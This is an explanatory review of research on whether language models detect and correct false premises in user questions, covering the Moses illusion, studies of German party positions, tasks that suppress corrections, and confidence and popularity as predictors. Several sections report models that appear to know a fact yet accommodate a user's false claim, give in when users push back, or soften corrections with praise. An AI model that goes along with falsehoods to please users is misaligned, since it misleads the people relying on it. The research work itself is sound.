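Whether the error goes unnoticed depends on how well the wrong name fits the rest of the question. Fame alone doesn't hide it, since Nixon is at least as famous as Moses. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) also attributes the illusion to how close in meaning the two names are. A leading explanation is that people check only part of a question against what they remember. Moses is a bearded Old Testament leader with a story about a flood of water, which is similar enough to Noah to pass a partial check.

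A shared surname can have the same effect. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes questions that ask for Louis Armstrong's famous words on first stepping onto the moon. Most people accept these questions, even though they know he was a jazz musician. This only works because both Armstrongs are famous and people already associate the surname with the moon landing.

In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong name, and could always choose "can't say". They gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the distorted questions. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.0. Offering money for right answers in later experiments helped only slightly, so laziness can't be the main cause. But some students may not have known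 the right names, since a separate group got only about 70% of them right when asked directly.

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested people on errors in their own field and found that expertise reduces the illusion. This parallels the argument that models should do better on famous entities because they know more about them. On the same question, though, familiarity can work against this benefit by making an error easier to miss.

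### Do language models have the same illusion?

Early language models missed false premises about famous entities, but these results are now mostly of historical interest. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 50 new questions with hidden errors for *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, such as "Which famous artist designed the famous church, la Sagrada Familia, located in Madrid?" The church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without comment, the researchers asked it separately where the church is, and counted the original reply as an illusion only if the model answered correctly.

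The larger GPT-3 models overlooked the error more often than the smaller ones, which often misunderstood the question or didn't know the relevant fact. GPT-3-davinci-003 overlooked the error 72% of the time and caught it 18% of the time. Up to a point, then, more knowledge made models more likely to overlook the error. ChatGPT-3.5 caught 74% of the errors and ChatGPT-4 caught 88%, while people caught 26%. OpenAI derived ChatGPT-3.5 from davinci-003 and the two are probably of similar size, so the improvement probably came more from training than from extra knowledge. Every question contained an error, so the study couldn't measure false alarms.

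Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, did include sound questions. They asked models questions such as in which comic strip Snoopy is a black and white dog, replaced "dog" with "cat" or "mouse" in other versions, and told the models to reply "wrong" if they spotted an error. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT reported an error in 13% of questions with a close substitute, such as the cat, 17% of those with a more distant one, such as the mouse, and almost none of the sound questions. Vicuna, an open model, reported errors only about 2% of the time with either substitute. ChatGPT's small gap between close and distant substitutes was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out questions that appear as examples in the original psychology papers. Still, Zhu and colleagues also found that models did worse when the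 false answer was closely connected to the subject.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (October 2026) use the term "semantic illusion" more broadly, for any confident wrong answer that a model corrects when someone rephrases the question without adding information. If no rephrasing helps, they call the error a confabulation. Their term comes from the Moses illusion, but their questions came from ordinary trivia tests and contained no deliberate false premises.

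The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with different phrasings, instructions and settings. They then repeated the test with an added instruction allowing the models to say "I don't know". The table breaks down the questions the models got wrong.

| Type of error | Answer only | "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

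Allowing models to express doubt turned most confabulations into "I don't know" but left the share of illusions almost unchanged. If this also holds for false premises, then telling a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure should help mainly with obscure entities, about which it has little information. It would help less with a question like the one about Einstein's prize. But the study didn't record how popular its subjects were, so it doesn't show that illusions are more common for famous ones.

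The 62% figure probably overstates how often the models had learned the answer. For a typical question in the semantic-illusion group, Gemma answered only about 17% of 30 rephrasings correctly, and Llama 13%. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and more phrasings give a model more chances to guess correctly.

### When a model corrects a user who is right

Strong associations can also lead a model to reject a true premise. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a July 2026 post by the blogger shubhamg, describes a case involving the sitcom *Seinfeld*. In one episode, Jerry denies watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*, so his girlfriend, a police officer, has him take a lie-detector test. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only advises him that "it's not a lie if you believe it."

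The blogger sent Claude Opus 4.8 a badly typed message asking whether Jerry was embarrassed about liking that kind of show. The premise was true, but Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user in 19 of 30 trials, typically saying the character was George. In one earlier conversation, it also invented a girlfriend called Gwen and attributed George's famous line to Jerry. Opus 5 made the same kind of mistake in 2 of 30 trials, and Claude Fable 5 in none.

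Opus 4.8 didn't lack the fact, since it gave a wrong answer only once in 180 tries when the blogger asked directly who takes the test. The bad typing seems to have mattered only because the model was already prone to errors on this fact. In a later test, messy wording raised the rate of wrong corrections on the *Seinfeld* question from 1 in 8 to 5 in 8, but it caused none on five well-established facts. The blogger had also planted a small error in each messy message. Opus 4.8 caught it nearly every time on the well-established facts but only 1 time in 8 on the *Seinfeld* question, where it often objected to something true instead.

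Another of the blogger's tests covered eight facts and gave each model 40 messages with a true premise and 40 with a tempting false one. Opus 4.8 accepted 5 of the false premises and rejected 6 of the true ones. Opus 4.7, an older version, accepted 6 and rejected 1. Fable 5 made no errors. All 18 errors were on three sitcom questions, and none concerned real people.

A model can also avoid wrong corrections without knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never corrected the user in response to the badly typed message, but when the blogger asked who took the test, it was wrong all 36 times. It had apparently just agreed with the user. So a low false-alarm rate alone is weak evidence that a model knows the facts.

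This is one person's study, and its most striking result rests on a single question. With only 30 trials, Opus 5's real error rate on that question could be from about 2% to 21%. The blogger published a plan in advance but abandoned parts of it, and added the tests of messy wording later. All the systematic data come from Claude models, and other Claude models did most of the grading. An earlier grading method, which looked for the first name in each reply, produced about ten false findings before the blogger replaced it.

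The blogger thinks the George version is easier to recall because it suits his character and because people retell and condense scenes far more often than they rewatch them. This would explain why questions about famous fictional deaths caused no trouble, since many retellings repeat the correct version. But the study didn't count how often either version of the *Seinfeld* scene appears in training text. Researchers could count both versions in OLMo's training text and then test whether the model makes the same mistake.

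## Does a model that knows the fact correct the premise?

Models could flag more false premises about popular subjects because they have more knowledge of them, but only if they use that knowledge to correct the user. Several studies checked whether a model had a fact, then gave it a question or request that got the fact wrong. Models often passed the check and still went along with the error. The studies measured how often this happened but not popularity, so they don't show whether it happens more with obscure subjects.

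### German party positions

Lachenmaier and colleagues took their facts from Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool run by Germany's Federal Agency for Political Education that lets voters compare their views with those of the parties. For the 2024 European elections, parties stated whether they agreed with each of 38 claims, such as that Germany should replace the euro with a national currency. The study used 147 party-claim pairs, covering Die Linke (left), the SPD (centre-left), the CDU/CSU (centre-right) and the AfD (far right).

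The AfD, for example, favours permanent border controls between EU countries. The researchers asked directly whether the party was in favour of them (correct answer: yes) and whether it was not in favour (correct answer: no). They also asked whether voters resented the fact that the AfD was not in favour, which takes the false claim for granted. They wrote similar questions with five other verbs, including "discover" and "regret", for a total of 882 loaded questions. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered each question three times.

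| Model | Direct questions answered correctly | False premise accommodated | Imprecise reply | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.6% | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

To test whether a lack of knowledge explained these low rejection rates, the researchers grouped the loaded questions by how many of the six direct answers about the same fact were correct. Zero or one correct answers counted as a false belief, two or three as weak knowledge, four or five as moderate, and all six as firm.

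They also scored the three replies to each loaded question, giving 0 points for accommodating the premise, 1 for being imprecise and 2 for rejecting it, for a total of 0 to 6. A total of 4 could mean two rejections and an accommodation, or one rejection and two imprecise replies. The published scores therefore give only a range for each group's rejection rate, shown in the last column.

| GPT-4o's knowledge of the fact | Accommodated all three times | Rejected all three times | Share of all replies that rejected the premise |
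|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 85.4% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Weak | 40.6% | 6.3% | 10–21% |
| Moderate | 31.3% | 9.1% | 17–32% |
| Firm | 8.3% | 52.7% | 61–70% |

GPT-4o rejected false premises much more often when it knew the relevant fact. Most of the increase came between moderate and firm knowledge, so a model that is usually right about a fact may still seldom reject a premise that contradicts it. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions correctly, 30% to 39% of its replies didn't reject the premise.

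The figure for false beliefs is less reliable than it looks. The published percentages imply that the group had 48 questions, made from eight party positions with six verbs each. Seven of the eight positions belonged to the SPD. The rejection rates for weak and moderate knowledge may also overstate how often false premises were flagged, because the annotators counted "I don't know" as a rejection.

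The other two models' responses depended much less on what they knew. Mistral accommodated the premise all three times on 33% of questions where it had firm knowledge and 27% where it had a false belief. Llama mostly gave vague replies. The share of its questions that scored 4 or more rose from 20% with false beliefs to 52% with firm knowledge, but its direct answers were barely better than guessing overall. Random yes-or-no guesses would get all six answers right for about one fact in 64, or about two of the 147, so part of Llama's "firm knowledge" may be luck.

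Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models copy human politeness, since people tend to avoid contradicting each other. GPT-4o got 89.5% of direct questions right when the answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no, and Mistral got 80.1% and 43.1%. These results fit their explanation, but a habit of answering yes would produce the same numbers.

### Why did GPT-4o reject more false premises about the AfD?

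GPT-4o rejected 60.5% of the false premises about the AfD, compared with 39.9% for Die Linke and 26% for each of the other two parties. When its knowledge was weak, it rejected the premise all three times for 25% of the AfD questions, 8% of the CDU/CSU questions and none of the others. The researchers note that people argue more about the AfD and Die Linke than about centrist parties, and suggest that GPT-4o may have learned to challenge claims about controversial subjects. If so, a model could reject false premises about these subjects more often even when it lacks the relevant fact.

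The evidence for this is thin, because only 24 AfD questions fell into the weak group. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o had firm knowledge for 69% of the AfD questions, 49% for Die Linke, 31% for the SPD and 26% for the CDU/CSU. The parties' rejection rates follow almost the same order. Among the questions where its knowledge was firm, GPT-4o rejected the premise all three times for 46% to 57%, depending on the party, so most of the gap between parties probably comes from differences in knowledge.

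Facts about a famous entity can be little known, as with George H.W. Bush's schooling. The CDU/CSU led the German government for 16 years until 2021, yet GPT-4o had firm knowledge of its positions least often.

The study has other limits. The parties' statements may have appeared after the models' training ended. The researchers collected replies to loaded questions with true premises but didn't analyse them, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o also challenged more true premises about the AfD.

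### False premises inside ordinary tasks

Newer models than GPT-4o also leave out corrections when the false premise is part of a task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false premises, each in two forms. One was a short request, such as to summarise Einstein's Nobel speech on relativity. The other also said who the user was, specified the format and length they wanted, and discouraged extra comments.

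In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, and it pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. When the same request came from someone writing a literature review who wanted formal prose and nothing beyond the outline, the model described the car's "public debut" in 2008.

The table shows the share of premises each model corrected.

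| Model | Short request | Inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The second column overstates how often a user would see this. The researchers tried up to ten task versions of each premise and counted the correction as lost if the model fully accepted the premise in any of them. If each version had an independent 20% chance of getting the model to accept the premise, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), which is about how often GPT-5.1 failed. In a separate test with one task version of each premise, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the premises, DeepSeek-V3.2 60.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 4.0%. With the short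 request, these rates were 0.7%, 3.3% and zero.

Some details of the task mattered much more than others. Across six models, adding only the user's background raised full acceptance by 0.4 percentage points on average. A length limit added 8.9 points, a mild line discouraging extra comments added 10.1, and a request with all the details together added 32.6. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the effect of length limits, since Gemini 3 Flash accepted 14.7% of the premises with no limit, 29.3% with a limit of 50 words and 39.5% with a limit of 3,000.

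Some requests came close to telling the model not to correct anything. GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of premises when the request set only a word limit, 61.0% when it also told the model there was no need to verify the basics, and 90.0% when it told the model to state the claim as fact without caveats. A model that complies with this last request may be following instructions rather than missing the error. When a more forceful version told the model to ignore its safety guidelines, GPT-5.1 accepted 38.0%, perhaps because it had been trained to refuse suspicious requests.

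*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) avoids this problem because its requests don't discourage corrections. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false statements from a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They asked directly whether each statement was true, and also wrote as a student looking for search terms related to it or a professor looking for papers on it. Most models objected less often to the student's and professor's requests than to the direct question. They also objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

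The two Qwen 3.5 models were the exception, showing little difference between the kinds of request. Over 95% of their written reasoning contained the word "wait", compared with 2.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When the researchers made models begin their replies with "Wait a minute", the models objected more often, and in English some objected as often as when asked directly. The phrase added no facts, so some models must already have had the knowledge. It also caused some false alarms.

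Even when a model objected, the correction could be hard to spot. Models objected in 65.3% of replies to the student and professor, but 29.4% of all these replies mixed the objection with praise or agreement. In an experiment with 300 people, English speakers read replies to false statements and rated how accurate the statements were. They rated a statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after an explicit correction and 28.7% after an indirect one. Studies that count any hint of doubt as a flag will therefore overstate how often users learn that they were wrong.

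### Giving in when a user insists

Some models also accept false claims when users argue, even if they know the fact. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, tested two Qwen models in conversations that open with a subtly false claim, after which the user pushes back up to four times. When asked outright to pick the true statement, the models did so over 98% of the time. The rate was still above 95% for conversations in which they had accepted the falsehood in their first reply. The researchers had filtered the 6,914 samples in this check, which may have raised the scores.

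Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether models give up answers they consistently choose. They had GPT-5.4 answer multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business 50 times each, then suggested a new, wrong option. Depending on the subject, the model switched to the wrong option 5.5% to 16.6% of the time when all 50 answers had agreed, and 16.3% to 29.9% when they had varied.

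GPT-5.4 gave up consistent answers less often, but still gave up some. The researchers counted switches whether or not the original answer was correct, so some of the abandoned answers were wrong. The user also disputed an answer the model had already given, whereas a false premise comes before the model has said anything.

### Does the model register the error internally?

Chen and colleagues argue that a model still detects a false claim inside a task but doesn't act on it. They studied this in Qwen 3.5 9B, using the 134 premises that the model corrected in a short request but accepted in a task.

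They looked at how surprising the model found the words of the false claim, using a measure called perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the claim, and *P* is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A claim with two tokens of probability 0.5 and 0.125 would have a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The perplexities of the same claims in the two settings correlated at 0.96. The model's internal representations of the claim were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

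This is weak evidence that the model detects an error. The claim has the same wording in both settings, so we would expect similar numbers whether or not the model knows the fact. A more convincing test would check whether the model assigns a lower probability to "2008", the false launch year for Tesla's Model S, than to "2012", the true one, but the researchers report no comparison with true premises. Qwen's corrections of the same claims in the short requests are better evidence that it knew these facts.

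Chen and colleagues also measured attention, or how much the model draws on earlier words as it prepares its reply. In the early layers, the false claim received about 0.6 times as much attention inside a task as in the short request. In later layers it received 2 to 2.3 times as much, but by then the model's internal state had already moved towards complying. They take this as a sign that the task diverts the model from an error it has detected. But the model might instead never detect the error, because less early attention could lead it to check the claim less thoroughly, as people seem to do in the Moses illusion.

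To test their explanation, they computed the average difference between the model's internal states in the two settings and added it to those states while the model replied to the task requests. This raised the correction rate on the 134 premises from 0% to 58.2%, counting replies that only expressed doubt as corrections. In a smaller test, the model corrected 10% of premises when they added a random change of the same size. Adding the computed difference also cut the model's accuracy on a general reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%. The researchers didn't try it on true premises, so it may just make the model object more often.

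Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, provide the comparison that is missing here, though for a different kind of question. They gave 11 models problems that have no answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, along with similar problems that do. For each model, they found the direction in its internal activity that best separates the two kinds:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_U - \mu_A}{\lVert \mu_U - \mu_A \rVert}$$

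One method takes a model's average internal state for unanswerable problems and its average for answerable ones, after removing the features that answerable problems share. A new problem's position along the direction between these averages separated unanswerable from answerable problems with an average AUROC of 0.939, even before the model had written anything. Yet the models still often answered the unanswerable problems.

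This direction was nearly unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. The cosine between them averaged 0.087, where 0 means unrelated. Du and Hu think models detect that a problem is impossible, but that this detection doesn't trigger the refusals they learned in safety training. When they pushed Mistral 7B's internal activity along the direction for impossible problems, the share of its answers that identified a problem as invalid changed by 33 to 44 percentage points more than with a random push. Effects were less consistent in the other three models they tested closely.

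It is less clear that models also recognise false premises about the world. When Du and Hu applied the same kind of signal to the false-premise questions written by Hu and colleagues, the AUROC ranged from 0.59, not much better than chance, to 0.90. A model can learn from many examples that division by zero has no answer, but it may have seen George Rankin's occupation only a few times.

An internal signal also doesn't prove that the model uses it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared the information in models' internal states with the information in their output probabilities. Most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities, but the models' threshold for a verdict was misplaced. After correcting for this, using the internal states improved AUROC by only 0.008 to 0.076 over the output probabilities. Some models that seem to detect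 an error but don't point it out may therefore only need a lower threshold for objecting, which would also cause more false alarms.

### How much of the difference can popularity explain?

The earlier formula for the flagging rate, *F* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*r*, assumes that a model corrects every false premise it can judge. To drop that assumption, let *k* be the share it can judge and would correct in a short request, and let *c* be the share of those that it still corrects in the request a user actually makes. With *r* as before, the flagging rate is then:

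$$F = kc + (1-k)r$$

If *c* and *r* are the same for famous and obscure people, the gap between their flagging rates is:

$$F_{\text{famous}} - F_{\text{obscure}} = (k_{\text{famous}} - k_{\text{obscure}})(c-r)$$

The credulous model from the earlier example has a *k* of 90% for famous people and 10% for obscure ones, and an *r* of 5%. In short requests *c* is 100% by definition, so the gap between famous and obscure people is 76 points. When the premises were inside tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 69% of those it had corrected in short requests, which would shrink the gap to 51 points. GPT-5.1 corrected 10%, which would shrink it to 4 points. Both percentages come from the strict test with up to ten task versions. The test with one task version suggests that GPT-5.1 kept about 70% of its corrections, which would make its gap about 52 points.

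A study could therefore find that popularity has a large effect with plain questions and almost none with requests for essays or summaries, even if the model knew the same facts both times. The choice of model could also matter more than whether the prompt is about Edgar Allan Poe or the lesser-known George Rankin.

The formula assumes that *c* doesn't depend on popularity, which may be wrong. GPT-4o defended facts about German parties much more reliably when its knowledge was firm, and models probably have firmer knowledge of well-documented facts. If so, popularity would increase both how much a model knows and how often it acts on what it knows. But for some famous subjects, strong associations could have the opposite effect by making a false premise sound right.

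Chen and colleagues tested 291 false premises that Qwen 3.5 9B had corrected in short requests. When these appeared inside tasks, the model fully accepted 28% of those that credited an achievement to the wrong person, but 68% of those about product versions that didn't exist. The second group had only 38 premises, and the researchers didn't measure popularity. But the difference fits the two ways to reject a premise, since a wrong credit contradicts a fact the model knows, while the model often has only the lack of a record as evidence against an invented product. If corrections based on a missing record are the first to disappear inside a task, models should accept false premises about obscure people most often, because they seldom know a specific fact that contradicts them.

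## Does the model's confidence predict flagging better than popularity does?

A model's confidence in the underlying fact is probably a better predictor of flagging than popularity is, but its confidence in its answer to the loaded question is probably a poor predictor, at least when the premise is a plausible mistake about something familiar. No study appears to have compared these predictors directly on flagging, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

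Answer confidence is the model's confidence in its reply to the question as asked. Confidence in the fact is the probability the model assigns to the right answer in a direct knowledge check. A premise check asks the model whether the question rests on a false premise, and the score is the probability of "yes". The invented numbers below show how much the three can differ.

| Measure | "In what year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" | "Which bands did George Rankin play in?" |
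|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 95% for "1921" | 5% for the name of a band |
| Confidence in the fact | 90% for "the photoelectric effect" | 30% for "politician" |
| Premise check | 70% for "yes" | 50% for "yes" |

Answer confidence is high for the Einstein question because he did receive the 1921 prize, though not for the reason the question gives. A program that objected whenever answer confidence was low would accept this false premise and object to the one about Rankin's bands. It would probably also object to "When did George Rankin become a major general?", which has no false premise but asks for an obscure date.

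Popularity has a different weakness in that it can't show which premises about Rankin are false. His page views are the same whether a question's premise is true or false. At most, popularity can predict how well a model will tell true premises from false ones.

A score can therefore be useful for separating false premises from sound ones or for predicting which false premises a model will flag. Most studies of confidence test only the first use.

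### Can confidence separate false premises from sound ones?

The most detailed test is in Benedikt Wagner's *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (July 2026). Wagner took 500 sound questions and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE, a set of Reddit questions that Yu and colleagues annotated. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered each question "in a few words", with a limit of 24 tokens. Wagner checked how well various scores separated the two kinds of question.

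| Score | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.49–0.58 |
| Model asked whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Model asked whether its own answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Premise check | 0.64–0.67 for four models, 0.43 for Qwen 2.5 3B |
| Words in the question, with no language model | 0.59 |
| Trained classifier on internal states | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average internal states | 0.74–0.78 |

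Answer confidence was close to useless for predicting flagging. Four of the five AUROCs were within 0.05 of 0.5, a difference that chance alone could produce with about 250 questions of each kind in the test half of the data. The best result, 0.58 for Qwen 2.5 14B, was no better than that of a simple classifier that used only the words in the question.

This makes sense given the kind of mistakes people make on Reddit. Take an invented example, "Why do people use only 10% of their brains?" The premise is a common myth, so a model can write a fluent explanation with high confidence in every word. The 24-token limit may also have hurt answer confidence, since these questions call for a paragraph of explanation.

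Wagner didn't test methods that sample several answers. One of these is semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Here *p*꜀ is the share of answers in group *c*. If all five answers mean the same thing, the score is zero. If three mean one thing and two mean another, it is 0.67.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while classifiers trained on internal states reached 0.77 to 0.92. A model that has learned a misconception will repeat it in every sample, so the samples agree and semantic entropy is low. Repeated sampling would probably miss many of the false premises in CREPE for the same reason.

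The premise check did better, but the models leaned heavily toward judging questions sound. Qwen 2.5 7B put the average probability that a question was sound at 93% for sound questions and 84% for false-premise questions. It ranked the two kinds better than chance, but a 50% cut-off would have passed nearly all the questions as sound.

When instructed to look for errors, Qwen 2.5 7B challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly challenged 57% of sound questions under a similar instruction. Yet Qwen rated sound questions as 93% likely to be sound in a different format.

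Wagner then used a classifier on each model's internal states to decide which questions should get the instruction. The table shows the results for 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions per model.

| When the model got the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises challenged | Llama 3.1 8B: sound questions challenged | Qwen 2.5 7B: false premises challenged | Qwen 2.5 7B: sound questions challenged |
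|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| For a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| For the 35% that looked most suspicious | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

In this balanced sample, the share of Llama's challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, so the paper overstates the gain when it describes the precision of challenges as roughly tripling. If a quarter of questions had false premises, as on Reddit, the share would rise from 30% to 50%. Many challenges also offered the wrong correction. An automatic comparison with the annotators' corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises, though some of the rest were probably valid corrections in different words.

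Even the internal signal is too weak to filter out false-premise questions without also rejecting most sound ones. Wagner set thresholds meant to keep models from answering more than 15% of false-premise questions. On new questions, the four models that passed a statistical check of this limit answered 7% to 9% of the false-premise questions, but only 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

Higher figures for internal signals usually come from easier tests. On SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no definite answer, the same kind of classifier reached 0.97 to 0.99. But using only the words of the questions gave 0.87, because the unanswerable questions were often philosophical and the rest weren't.

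The CREPE experiment can't show whether confidence predicts flagging better than popularity does. Most of its questions are about how things work, not about a particular person or place, and Wagner didn't measure popularity. The experiment also can't show whether confidence predicts flagging at all. With the ordinary prompt, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Qwen 2.5 7B explicitly challenged any false premise, so flagging didn't vary.

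### Why does answer confidence work for invented countries?

Wagner got a very different result with factual questions about countries that don't exist. Answer confidence separated these questions from the same ones about well-known countries with an AUROC of 0.90. Wagner ran this test only on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model.

To name a country's capital, a model needs a fact tied to that country's name. An invented country has no such fact, so many cities are about equally plausible and none gets a high probability. The question about brains instead calls for an explanation, and the model's training data contains many explanations that accept the myth. Low answer confidence shows that the training favours no single reply, so it often won't appear when a false premise concerns a familiar subject.

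If this is right, answer confidence should work better for George Rankin's bands than for Einstein's prize. But popularity would also separate invented countries from famous ones perfectly, since an invented country has no page views and a famous one has millions. Confidence is only worth adding if it helps predict flagging among entities of similar popularity.

Wagner includes a small, relevant test that used facts about real countries. The task was to distinguish obscure countries that the models couldn't handle reliably, such as Nauru and Comoros, from well-known ones.

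| Fact | Model | Output only | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Official languages | Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Currencies | Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Capitals | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Official languages | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.45 | 0.87 |

The output score that had worked for invented countries did about as well as chance on obscure real ones. This may be partly because the models knew some of the obscure countries, but Wagner treated all of them as unknown, even when the model's answer was right.

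The internal signal seemed to contain information that popularity doesn't. It still reached 0.96 on a subset of 30 groups of questions about capitals, chosen so that a measure of prominence did no better than chance. However, these questions didn't contain false premises, and the sets had only 28 to 59 groups.

Confidence also does much worse when every name is invented and the aim is to predict how the model will respond. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes a test, NonExistentRefusal, that asks about things that don't exist. The average uncertainty of the tokens in a reply predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.44, give or take about 0.13, which is consistent with chance. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58.

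This comes closer to predicting flagging than Wagner's test does, because the names are equally obscure and only the replies differ. A model's token probabilities may look much the same whether it confidently refuses or confidently fabricates. The two results suggest that answer confidence can help detect that a name is unfamiliar without predicting whether the model will say so.

### How much do popularity and confidence overlap?

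Models tend to be more confident and more often right about popular subjects. In the first version of *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni and colleagues found that models also judge their own knowledge better on popular subjects. If popularity and confidence rise together, a study that measures only one may attribute the other's effect to it.

A partial correlation removes this overlap. If *P* is popularity, *C* is confidence and *F* is flagging, the correlation between popularity and flagging at a fixed level of confidence is:

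$$r_{PF\cdot C} = \frac{r_{PF} - r_{PC}\,r_{CF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PC}^2)(1-r_{CF}^2)}}$$

Nobody appears to have published the real correlations, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that popularity correlates with flagging at 0.30, confidence correlates with flagging at 0.40, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.50. Holding confidence fixed lowers popularity's correlation with flagging from 0.30 to 0.13, while holding popularity fixed lowers confidence's correlation only from 0.40 to 0.30.

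Ni and colleagues have since revised and retitled their paper *Popular but Wrong*. The new version uses partial correlations to study what correlates with answer confidence. Its questions are about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and all of them have true premises.

The popularity of the entity in the question correlated only weakly with the model's confidence (partial correlations of 0.04 to 0.26 across models and topics). The number of times that entity and the model's answer appeared together in Wikipedia correlated much more strongly with confidence for films and songs (0.17 to 0.61), but hardly at all for basketball players' birthplaces, because players and cities rarely appear together.

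The researchers also tested how well each signal predicts whether an answer is right. They chose a cut-off for each signal on half of the data, then measured how often it was correct on the other half. When a model got more than 75% or fewer than 25% of the questions right, they balanced the sample, so guessing would score about 50%. The table shows averages across the models.

| Signal | Films | Songs | Basketball | Average |
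|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 81.9% | 80.7% | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| Popularity of the entity in the question | 70.3% | 68.3% | 55.0% | 64.5% |
| Popularity of the answer | 67.7% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| Co-occurrence count | 87.6% | 87.3% | 62.0% | 79.0% |
| Confidence and co-occurrence count | 89.5% | 88.4% | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Confidence and all three popularity signals | 91.4% | 88.0% | 71.8% | 83.7% |

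Confidence predicted flagging better than entity popularity did on every topic. Adding entity popularity to confidence raised the average by less than one point, to 77.9%, so measures like page views add little once confidence is known. The co-occurrence count predicted flagging about as well as confidence on average, and it added useful information beyond confidence.

Adding the co-occurrence count modestly improved how well a small neural network told right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.840 with only the model's confidence as input and 0.877 with the count added. The paper also reports that popularity signals cut average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254, but most of that drop came from retraining the confidence scale. The network given confidence alone matched scores to accuracy nearly as well as the one that also had the count.

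The count still helped when the researchers trained the network on some models and tested it on others, raising the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861. The advantage was smaller across topics, at 0.845 against 0.828. Asking the model to estimate popularity helped less than using real counts, raising the average verdict to 79.0% at best.

These results might not carry over to false premises. If someone asks "At which university did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?", a model that goes along with the premise will probably answer "Harvard", where he founded Facebook. The model's confidence in that answer may be high, and "Zuckerberg" and "Harvard" appear together in many documents. Both signals would then suggest that the answer is reliable, because neither measures whether Zuckerberg founded Google.

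Popularity can also raise a model's confidence in the wrong answer. In the multiple-choice tests in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the option a model picked was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular picks to 3% for the most popular. The 3% is probably partly due to how the researchers chose the wrong options, but confidence should still have fallen if it tracked accuracy.

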